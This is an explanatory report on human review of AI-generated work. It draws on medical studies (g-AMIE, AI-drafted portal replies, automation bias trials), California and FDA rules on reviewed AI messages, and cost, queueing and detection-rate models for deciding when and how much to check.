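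Purolea had also probably left more production and laboratory work undone than paperwork. Validating a process requires making and testing batches, and the missing checks on ingredients and finished products require laboratory tests. The company would still have to pay for this testing, although AI can draft a test plan in minutes.

AI weakens a protection that could be taken for granted when the rules were issued in 1978. Someone who wrote a procedure by hand usually had to learn something about the rules first, so a company with no expertise would have struggled to produce a convincing set of documents. With AI, it can produce one in an afternoon, and the quality unit's review may be the first time anyone who knows the rules sees it.

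## Medical advice: a clinician approves each message

Purolea relied on AI-written documents that its quality unit had not reviewed. Health systems that use LLMs to answer patients already employ doctors and nurses who can approve each message before the patient sees it. Google has tested a strict version of this review, in which a model may interview the patient but only a physician can release advice. Some hospitals use a looser version in their patient portals, the secure websites where patients write to their care team. A model drafts the whole reply and a clinician edits it.

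### Where g-AMIE has to stop

g-AMIE, a research system that Google presented in July 2025, asks patients about their symptoms in a text chat. It must not give "individualized medical advice". Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, define this as a diagnosis for the particular patient or a recommendation tailored to them, such as a drug, a test or a referral. The system has three agents, each an LLM with its own instructions. All of them run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model.

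The dialogue agent conducts the interview in three phases. It first takes a general history, including past illnesses, medicines and family background. Once it can list some possible diagnoses, it asks questions that help tell them apart. Finally, it summarizes the conversation, asks the patient to correct or add anything, and explains that a physician will review the case. In one test case, an actor playing a woman with stomach pain mentioned only at this last stage that she had vomited something like coffee grounds, a possible sign of bleeding.

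g-AMIE's guardrail agent screens each reply before the patient sees it and makes up to three attempts to rewrite any that contains advice. When one patient asked whether the problem could be something like cancer, g-AMIE answered that it could not provide a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

Medical advice can be hard to recognize. Three medical students labeled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier conversations, with only 80% agreement. The guardrail model matched the final labels 96% of the time. At about 13 turns per conversation, it would misclassify at least one turn in roughly four out of ten conversations, if its errors were independent. Some of these errors would be false alarms, which only cause needless rewording.

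After the interview, the third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts. "Subjective" covers what the patient reports, "objective" covers measurements such as temperature, "assessment" lists possible diagnoses with reasons, and "plan" sets out tests, treatment and follow-up. The agent completes the first two parts before it proposes a diagnosis, and drafts a message to the patient last. It has to enter "N/A" wherever the interview produced no information, so the reviewer can see some of the gaps.

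The physician sees the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. They can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The physician can also compare the note with what the patient wrote, which isn't possible in a typical final review.

### Sixty simulated patients

Actors played each of 60 written cases three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice, and they wrote their own notes and messages. More experienced primary care physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had conducted the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

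| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individualized advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |
| Diagnostic quality improved by the reviewer's edits | 7% | 17% | 20% |

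Google's researchers warn against concluding from this result that the system is better than clinicians. Doctors learn to connect their questions to a diagnosis and normally tell the patient what they think, and none of the participants had training in this workflow. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, write that the test would likely "significantly underestimate clinicians' capabilities". The study also used cases with known answers and actors, who are not an exact substitute for real patients. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

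Comparing g-AMIE's output before and after editing is more informative here because it shows what the human check changed. The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and worsened them in 13. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that regression toward the mean could partly explain this, since a good draft has more room to get worse than better. Edits also tended to worsen g-AMIE's choice of tests and improve its follow-up plans.

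The reviewers made some useful edits that may not have affected the ratings. They consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented, and in the coffee-grounds case the reviewer added safety advice to the patient's message. But they approved 56 of the 60 messages, while the independent physicians considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of the cases. In 43% of cases, the physicians thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly. The two groups may have had different readers in mind, because some reviewers edited notes for billing or for other doctors as well as for the patient. Even so, a reviewer's approval in this study was weak evidence that another physician would have approved the same message.

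Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. If such a consultation takes 20 minutes, the review takes 12. The four cases in 60 that the reviewers did not approve would still need a consultation. Including that time raises the average to about 13 minutes per case, a saving of about a third. The comparison also draws on two separate experiments and uses typed consultations, so it doesn't show how much time a clinic would save on ordinary visits.

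Reviewers found the work demanding. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the human ones and took slightly longer to review, and many edits only shortened them. Reviewers often deleted the reasons for the diagnosis, which another physician would need in order to check it.

Because the review happens after the chat, one physician can work through cases whenever they have time, but a patient with an urgent symptom also has to wait until someone opens the case. In interviews, reviewers asked for options beyond sending the message or requesting a follow-up, including calling the patient directly or sending an ambulance.

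### Real patients, with a physician watching

Google's next study removed the delay by having a physician watch every chat live. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE before an urgent care appointment at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The physician could stop the chat if, for example, the patient became very distressed or the advice could cause harm. No physician had to stop a chat, but with 100 chats, the true rate could still be about one stop in 30.

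Independent evaluators rated AMIE's and the doctors' diagnoses about equally. The doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective, as one would expect, since AMIE could not see medical records or examine patients. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the correct one in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chats saved time. Live observation occupies a physician for the whole chat, on top of the appointment that follows. Using it permanently would probably take more physician time than it saved.

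### Portal drafts that differ from what clinicians write

In patient portals, the model's draft may include a diagnosis or a treatment. Collecting information and giving advice are then not separate steps, and the clinician's edit of the draft is the only checkpoint.

Early trials of AI-drafted replies to patients had mixed results. In a 2023 pilot at Stanford, 162 clinicians used the drafts only 20% of the time on average, and Physician's Weekly reports no change in the time they spent reading or writing messages. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reports that 58% of GPT-4's drafts were acceptable without editing and 7% were unsafe if left unedited. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that, in real use, clinicians rarely used the drafts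 and nearly always had to edit them. Many clinicians felt that their workload had fallen, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

The largest study so far is from Dartmouth and was presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) draws on 146,000 conversations between primary care clinicians and 10,105 patients. About 144,000 of these served as training data, and the tests used three sets of 100 to 300 messages each. Clinicians had written the replies themselves, since the hospital does not allow the team's models on live messages. Software compared each model's draft with a clinician's reply and estimated what that clinician would have changed, but nobody in the study edited a draft for a real patient.

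The drafts differed from the replies in a consistent way. The table shows the share of messages with each kind of content, averaged over three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. The adapted versions had extra training on examples built around these kinds of content.

| Content | Clinicians | Models without adaptation | Adapted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 99% |
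| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

Without adaptation, the models gave assessments and treatment plans in cases where clinicians often asked a question first. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and wrote about constant nausea. The model's draft reply suggested that the medication might require changes in diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. Checking the draft sentence by sentence would not reveal the missing question, just as it would not reveal what is missing from an incomplete manufacturing procedure.

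*Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, an analysis of 201 AI-drafted replies, also found that 37% of replies to general, non-clerical messages had shortcomings in how they gathered information.

### What "26% less editing" means

Dartmouth reports that adapting the models to individual physicians can reduce editing by 26%. That figure is an estimate from the comparison software. The paper did not test such adaptation but calls for it as a next step.

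The estimate is an F1 score. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's own reply that the draft already contains. The best result, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43. An example with those values is a draft of 15 sentences for a clinician who would have written seven, with three sentences in common:

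F1 = 2 × 3 / (15 + 7) = 0.27

The clinician deletes 12 of the draft's 15 sentences and writes four, which makes 16 changes. Deleting the whole draft and writing all seven sentences of the final message would take 22, so the draft reduces editing by 6/22, or 27%. But a clinician who never received a draft would only write seven sentences. Compared with that, the draft saves writing three sentences but adds 15 to read and 12 to delete. A clinician may therefore save or lose time even if editing falls by 26%.

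Adaptation also added little to the best score. Gemini scored 0.23 with a plain prompt and 0.26 when the prompt described the themes of a good reply, while the same change lowered Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score from 0.25 to 0.22. These figures come from only 100 partly synthetic messages, because the team did not send real patient messages to commercial models. The small models gained more on the same messages. Their average rose from 0.16 to 0.20, and the best adapted one scored 0.25.

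Clinicians were hardly better than the models at predicting one another's replies. When the team used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24. A low score may only mean that two competent people would answer the same message differently, so it isn't proof that a draft is bad. A clinician might well send a colleague's reply without changing it.

The study did not measure how much editing a draft can need before it stops saving time. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guessed in comments to Dartmouth that drafts offer a substantial benefit only if physicians need to edit less than 30% of the content. He also said colleagues had the impression that drafts save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. The team plans to study actual editing time.

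By the study's measure, current drafts are far from Burdick's threshold, since a clinician would remove about 80% of the best model's text. A colleague's reply would also miss the threshold, since the clinician would remove about 74% of it. If the threshold is roughly right, either drafts must match each clinician's habits much more closely, or clinicians must accept text they would not have written. Accepting such text is easier, but it also lets errors through.

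### Planted errors that physicians sent on

Biro and colleagues tested this checkpoint in a 2025 simulation. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%) failed to address each error adequately. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

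Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35–45%) sent each faulty draft without any edit. Another four to eight missed the error but must have changed something else in the draft. A portal that records whether the clinician edited a message would count these messages as reviewed and corrected.

Even so, three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload. Some of that reduction probably came from checking the drafts less than they needed to.

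The miss rate in practice could be lower, because the patients were fictitious, so the physicians could not draw on years of knowing them and no one would come to harm. It could also be higher, because more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty and physicians may check less carefully when errors are rarer. The rates are also imprecise, since the simulation had only 20 physicians and four errors. Because every physician received drafts, the simulation did not measure how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves, so it doesn't isolate automation bias.

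The planted omissions most closely match the Dartmouth example. To notice that a draft is missing a question about pregnancy, the physician has to think about the patient's message before reading the draft. A portal could encourage this by prompting the physician for the main point of the reply before showing the draft, though this would take more time.

### California's exemption for reviewed messages

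California requires a warning on AI-generated clinical messages to patients unless a clinician reviews them. The California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services* (2024), better known as AB 3030, applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to generate messages to patients about clinical matters. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. In a phone message, the notice must come at both the start and the end.

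California Health and Safety Code § 1339.75 exempts a message from both requirements if it has been "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". It sets no minimum time or standard for the review. If a physician in Biro and colleagues' simulation read a faulty draft, missed the error and sent it, the message would apparently have been exempt. The patient would then have received the error without the notice that might have made them question it.

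There are reasonable arguments for the exemption. A doctor who signs a letter that an assistant drafted takes responsibility for its contents, and nobody expects the letter to name the assistant. Patients might also learn to ignore a notice that appears on every message, as people do with cookie banners. And the exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read the messages, which has some value even if the reading is imperfect.

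JD Supra's *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI* explains that the state's medical boards handle physicians who break the law, while clinics and hospitals face the penalties in their licensing rules. The boards expected to take complaints through their websites. But a patient who doesn't know that AI drafted a message has little reason to complain that nobody reviewed it properly.

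California added a second rule on September 30, 2026. *AB 1979* (California Legislature, 2026) leaves the exemption in place and bars health facilities from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that requires a license. When software informs a patient's care, the facility must take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment".

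Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. One would have required that a professional "exercises" this judgment when approving a decision, and several would have barred decisions based solely on the software's output. The final version protects the clinician's freedom to disagree with the software, which matters if an employer presses staff to follow it, but does not require anyone to show that they considered disagreeing.

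### The FDA's test: could a professional review the basis?

Under federal law, review by a professional can determine whether software counts as a medical device. Devices are subject to FDA oversight, which can include review before sale. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which tools fall outside the definition. FDA issued the current version on January 29, 2026, replacing one from three weeks earlier. Like most FDA guidance, the document is not binding, but the four criteria it interprets are set by statute.

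To stay outside the definition, software must meet all four:

1. It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

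For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what information the software needs, how its method works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data about the individual patient. The FDA also advises putting the most important information first and avoiding overload, a recommendation that g-AMIE's long notes did not meet.

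The FDA also does not consider the fourth criterion met when a decision is urgent, because a professional is unlikely to have time for the review, and it notes that urgency increases automation bias. A tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems can therefore be exempt from FDA oversight, while one that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours cannot. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still has not explained when a decision becomes "time-critical". A clinician with 60 portal messages to answer before going home may have as little time for each one as an emergency room colleague has for a decision.

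Software that makes recommendations directly to patients is a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk tools. The agency's oversight can therefore cover a recommendation made to a patient but not the same one made to a physician. g-AMIE's designers drew a similar line. The note that g-AMIE prepares resembles the output of one of the FDA's examples, a tool that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms and test results for a professional to finalize.

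A portal draft fits the criteria less well. It usually reaches the clinician as finished prose addressed to the patient, and if it recommends a treatment without reasons or sources, the clinician has little basis for reviewing it. A developer could add a short list of the facts from the record that the draft relied on. This would help the clinician catch wrong facts more than notice questions missing from the draft.

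### A signature or a check

None of the three rules depends on whether the reviewer finds errors. The table's last column describes behavior that would arguably comply with each rule as worded.

| Rule | What it requires | How a weak check could still comply |
|---|---|---|
| AB 3030 exemption | A licensed provider reads and reviews the message | The provider skims the draft and sends it |
| AB 1979 | A professional retains the ability to use independent judgment | The draft is editable, but the professional rarely changes it |
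| FDA's fourth criterion | The software enables a professional to review its basis | The screen offers an explanation that nobody opens |

AB 3030 comes closest to requiring a check, because someone has to read the message. The FDA's criterion concerns the product's design, so a developer can meet it before any clinician has used the software. That limit is sensible for an agency that regulates products and not the practice of medicine, but someone else then has to find out whether clinicians use the explanations.

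Legal responsibility gives clinicians a motive to check carefully, since a harmful message can lead to a lawsuit or the loss of their license. But reviewers in the g-AMIE study were told to act as if they were responsible for the patient, and other physicians still disagreed with many of their decisions. Clinicians also face legal consequences only if someone traces harm back to the message, while those with full inboxes feel time pressure every day.

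California could keep the AI notice on reviewed messages and add the name of the clinician who approved them. Clinics would then lose their incentive to count a glance as a review, but some patients might distrust a reply that their doctor had checked carefully.

A health system could also test its reviewers by planting errors in drafts, as the FDA could with Elsa, if software blocks those drafts before they reach a patient. AB 3030 gives health systems no incentive to do this, because the exemption applies to any message a clinician has read, even if that clinician misses every planted error.

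## How much a check catches, what it costs and how long it takes

A check is worth doing if the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost. Let p be the probability that an answer contains a serious error, d the share of such errors that the reviewer detects, and L the loss if one gets through. The review costs c, and the delay while the answer waits costs w. A team should then review when:

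p × d × L > c + w

Suppose 2% of a tool's answers about drug interactions contain a serious error, each such error costs $1,000 on average, and a pharmacist catches 60% of them. Checking an answer then prevents an average loss of $12 (0.02 × 0.6 × $1,000). If the check costs $5 of the pharmacist's time and $2 in delay, it is worth doing. If a better model halves the error rate, the benefit drops to $6, which is less than the $7 cost of the check.

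L is usually the hardest number to estimate. Instead of estimating it, a team can calculate the loss at which the decision flips, here $7 / (0.02 × 0.6), or about $583, and judge only whether a serious error costs more than that. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends a similar break-even figure for AI tools in general. In one example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, so it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

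### Reviewers who change correct answers

The rule so far assumes that a reviewer can only improve an answer. Let h be the share of correct answers that the reviewer makes wrong. If these new errors cost as much as the model's own, the condition becomes:

p × d × L − (1 − p) × h × L > c + w

If the pharmacist changes one correct answer in 100 to a wrong one (h = 0.01), the average loss is $9.80 per check (0.98 × 0.01 × 1,000). This reduces the benefit of a check from $12 to $2.20, which no longer covers its $7 cost. Even a small h matters because most of the answers are already correct before the check.

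In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians first answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease on their own, then saw the answer and citations of an AI system called CORA and gave a final answer. Over 736 decisions, seeing CORA's output raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

If the physicians are instead treated as a checkpoint on CORA, giving them the last word lowered accuracy by five points. The published counts imply that CORA's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%). The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong (d is about 34%), but with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right (h is about 10%).

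Real patients might change this, because a physician can examine them and ask questions. But CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model weaker than today's best. A stronger model would make fewer errors for physicians to catch and give more correct answers that they could wrongly change. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. It also reports that people often override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that trained experts do so the most.

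### Chow's rule and deferring to experts

The idea of declining to answer uncertain cases goes back at least to 1970, when Chow studied the trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and how often it declines. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule for a yes-or-no question. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for declining, the classifier should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answer no when it is below c, and otherwise decline. With c = 0.2, it answers yes above 80%, answers no below 20%, and declines in between.

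With a perfect reviewer (d = 1, h = 0), an error cost of 1 and no separate cost of delay, the decision rule reduces to p > c, which is Chow's rule. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that learning to defer to an expert generalizes this case by allowing the expert to be wrong too. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes one approach, which compares the estimated uncertainty of the model with that of the expert.

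Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of questions about children's doses and 20% of questions about import rules, while a pharmacist is wrong on 5% and 25%. The model is equally uncertain about both topics, but only the dose questions should go to the pharmacist. Review lowers the error rate by p × d − (1 − p) × h, where p is the model's error rate, d is the share of its wrong answers that review corrects, and h is the share of its correct answers that review makes wrong. A rule for sending questions to a reviewer should weigh this reduction against the cost of review.

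Escalation tools usually estimate how likely the model is to be wrong, but not how likely the reviewer is to be wrong. Estimating reviewer error requires records of how often each kind of reviewer is wrong on each kind of question, which few organizations are likely to have.

### Checking the riskiest items first

Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 items, of which 25 contain serious errors. Checking an item takes a reviewer three minutes and catches 80% of serious errors. Software flags 200 items as risky, including 15 of the 25 with serious errors.

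| Items checked | Hours | Errors present | Errors caught | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 25 | 20 | 2.5 hours |
| The flagged 200 | 10 | 15 | 12 | 50 minutes |
| The other 800 | 40 | 10 | 8 | 5 hours |

Checking everything takes an average of 2.5 hours per error caught, but the last 40 hours of checking catch only eight errors, or one every five hours. If avoiding an error is worth more than five hours of a reviewer's time, the team should check everything. If it is worth between 50 minutes and five hours, the team should check only the flagged items and accept that 13 errors will remain, including three in items that a person has read.

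These savings depend on how well the flag picks out errors. If the flagged fifth held only its proportional share of the errors, which is five, the reviewer would catch four of them in ten hours, no better than with a random selection. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, yet one needed human review of 39.2% of its tasks and the other 29.6% to reach the same reliability target of 76%.

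Cassell, Ologunowa and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, tested a review platform built on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, and found no way to tell which of its decisions were most likely to be wrong. When the model made an extraction error, the human reviewers had disagreed about the same item 61% of the time. Disagreement between people might therefore be a useful flag for likely errors, but two people would have to extract the data first, so the model would save little work.

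*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in US food aid payments and compares checking only the cases an AI flags with also reviewing some of the others. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the error target by checking flagged cases alone and 25 by adding ordinary review of other cases. With perfect flagging, the numbers were 21 and 27. The combined approach was more vulnerable to careless checking of flagged cases, because these received no further review. All the rates are assumptions, but a literature review can have the same weakness if reviewers treat a flagged item as settled once someone has looked at it.

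### How long to spend on each check

Spending three minutes on each item is also a choice. Lijo models a check as a search in which each further minute is equally likely to reveal an error that is still there. In the main example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to fix, while a missed error wastes 600 minutes. The first minute of checking finds about a fifth of the errors, and each one found saves 590 minutes. That minute is therefore worth spending only if p × 590 / 5 is greater than 1, where p is the error rate, so p must be above about 0.85%.

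Above that threshold, the best checking time is 5 × ln(p / 0.0085) minutes, which is about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts are wrong and less than one minute when 1% are. In both cases, about 0.85% of the finished work is still wrong. If a reviewer follows this rule, a better model saves checking time but makes the finished work more accurate only when the model's error rate falls below the threshold.

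A reviewer who believes the error rate is 1% when it is really 10% saves about 12 minutes per task but lets ten times as many errors through. Once those errors are accounted for, the loss is 33.5 minutes per task. A reviewer would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%, low enough to stop checking.

The exact numbers depend on the assumed search pattern. Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked figures in business briefs. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Human reviewers may respond differently.

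### Why a 19-fold gain can shrink to less than threefold

AgentSLR's 20-hour run replaces an estimated 385 hours of human work, a 19-fold speedup if nobody checks anything. If people still do 30% of the manual work, such as screening abstracts or checking extracted numbers, that adds 115.5 hours. The total is then 135.5 hours, and the speedup falls to 2.8-fold (385 / 135.5).

A faster model would barely change this. Cutting the run from 20 hours to ten would raise the gain to 3.1-fold, and even an instant run could not raise it above 3.3-fold. Halving the human share to 15% would raise it to almost fivefold. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that a tool cannot speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get.

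Lijo applies the same reasoning to GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. OpenAI said in its announcement that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. But when experts review every output, review time limits GPT-5's speedup to 3.6-fold. The GDPval paper puts the speedup at 1.12- to 1.39-fold after also counting the work that experts have to redo. Newer models need less rework, but even a perfect model could not exceed 3.6-fold if experts took as long to review its output.

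Time savings are more informative when they account for the human check. Measured this way, the median saving for data extraction was 41 minutes per study in research by Gartlehner and colleagues.

### When answers arrive faster than people can read them

A reviewer who spends three minutes on each answer can read 20 an hour. If a tool produces 30 an hour, 80 answers are unread after an eight-hour day, and 400 after a five-day week. An answer that arrives at the end of the week waits 20 working hours for its three-minute check. Each additional answer makes the later ones wait longer, so the delay cost w is not fixed.

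Answers can wait a long time even when the reviewer is keeping up. If answers arrive at random and checking times vary, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 3 × u / (1 − u) minutes, where u is the share of the reviewer's time spent checking. At 18 answers an hour, u is 0.9 and the average wait is 27 minutes. At 19 an hour, it is 57 minutes.

In stage-gated review, waiting can take much longer than checking. If a pipeline stops at three gates and each reviewer takes a working day to start, the answer arrives about three working days later, even if each check takes only half an hour. Final review stops the work only once. A team could let the pipeline continue while a check is pending, if it is willing to discard the later steps when the reviewer rejects the earlier one.

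Adding reviewers at one step can move the queue to a later step. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives the example of ICLR, a large AI conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 59.8% and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 31.9%, so each had about 14 papers instead of 12. Similarly, if a company hires more people to check extraction tables, the finished dossiers may then have to wait for its one senior statistician.

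The easiest way to clear a backlog is to read faster. At two minutes per answer, the reviewer could keep up with 30 an hour, and every answer would still be recorded as checked by a person. Faster reading would also lower d, but the manager would see only that the queue had disappeared.

### How many errors people catch

The 80% detection rate in the worked example is optimistic for some kinds of work. In Biro and colleagues' simulation of portal messages, physicians missed 65–75% of the planted errors. Controlled studies also show that errors in LLM advice carry over into people's decisions.

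In the randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half of them, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among physicians who read wrong advice was probably larger. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

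*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a similar trial with 72 physicians and a newer ChatGPT model. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result supports using flags to direct a reviewer's attention, but doesn't show which of the two cues helped.

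Citations can make reviewers less careful. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physician was initially right and CORA wrong in 48 decisions. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer, but in only eight of 23 when they thought at least one did. They had all committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, a common recommendation against automation bias. Explanations may not protect reviewers much better, since *AI Consilium* describes a randomized study in which visual explanations did not remove the effect of biased AI advice on clinicians.

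Reviewers can't reliably tell how well they are checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a controlled study in which 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed defects that produced no visible failure. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it.

Some reviewers do much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) covers 5,264 observations in which pathologists worked with AI assistance. The model was wrong in 120 of them, but only 12 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. These pathologists could see the tissue images and were trained to read them, whereas someone checking an LLM's summary often sees only the summary unless they open the source.

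### Trust in unchecked synthesis

A mandatory checkpoint doesn't guarantee a careful check. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built CoSLR, a systematic review tool that pauses for a person to approve the search strategy, the included papers and the final report. In a study published in September 2026, 63 people, mostly software engineering students and researchers, used it for about 15 minutes and completed a questionnaire.

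The 63 participants rated how far they trusted the generated summaries and reports "without additional human checking", from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The average was 3.02, the lowest among the positively worded items, but 22 participants (35%) answered 4 or 5. People who trusted the output more also tended to expect larger time savings (a rank correlation of 0.30). This may be because they planned to check less, or just because they liked AI tools.

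The researchers measured attitudes and did not observe anyone checking. Some participants may have understood "additional" checking as going beyond the mandatory approvals, which would make high trust less worrying. The researchers also did not measure how accurate CoSLR's summaries were, so it is impossible to say whether the 35% trusted them too much.

CoSLR's design gives more reason for concern than the survey does, because a reviewer can pass each checkpoint with one click. Islam and colleagues suggest varying how much work a checkpoint requires. The system could require a reviewer to open a cited source or confirm particular claims where an error would do the most damage. This would raise both c and d, so it makes sense for the included studies and main results but not for every item.

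### Rare errors are easier to miss

People often miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate, because students were slightly more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it.

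If the same effect applies to checking LLM answers, catching each error takes much more reviewer time as models improve. At three minutes per answer, a reviewer who detects 80% of errors spends about 38 minutes per error caught when 10% of answers are wrong. If only 1% are wrong and detection drops to 50%, that rises to ten hours, even though fewer errors escape overall. The experiment used students and cell images, and its lowest rate was 10%, so it can't show how far detection would fall among experts reading text with one error in 100.

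A falling number of corrections is therefore hard to interpret. The consultant Brice Dreamer, interviewed by O'Connell in *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, warns that a correction rate of zero or a sudden drop in review time might mean either that the AI has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking.

Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on a medical labeling platform. A third of the images had known answers, and participants were told whether they had labeled those correctly. When half of these feedback images were cancerous rather than a fifth, participants missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images but raised more false alarms. Planting errors among LLM answers and giving reviewers feedback on them could have the same effect.

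### Two checks with the same blind spot

If two independent checks each miss 20% of errors, together they miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2), which would be one of the 25 errors in the worked example.

Now suppose neither reviewer can see 10% of the errors, perhaps because both work from the same incomplete list of requirements. Each misses a ninth of the remaining errors, so each still catches 80% overall. The share that both miss is:

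0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11

Between two and three errors survive instead of one. A third reviewer with the same blind spot would lower the share of errors that survive only from 11.1% to 10.1%, while the product rule predicts 0.8%. The team would then do better to give someone different information than to add another reviewer.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through 11 AI review systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. If the systems' misses were independent, multiplying their miss rates would give an expected 0.02 errors missed by every system, but the actual number was seven. All seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Some of the systems were versions of the same model, which would also make their misses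 overlap.

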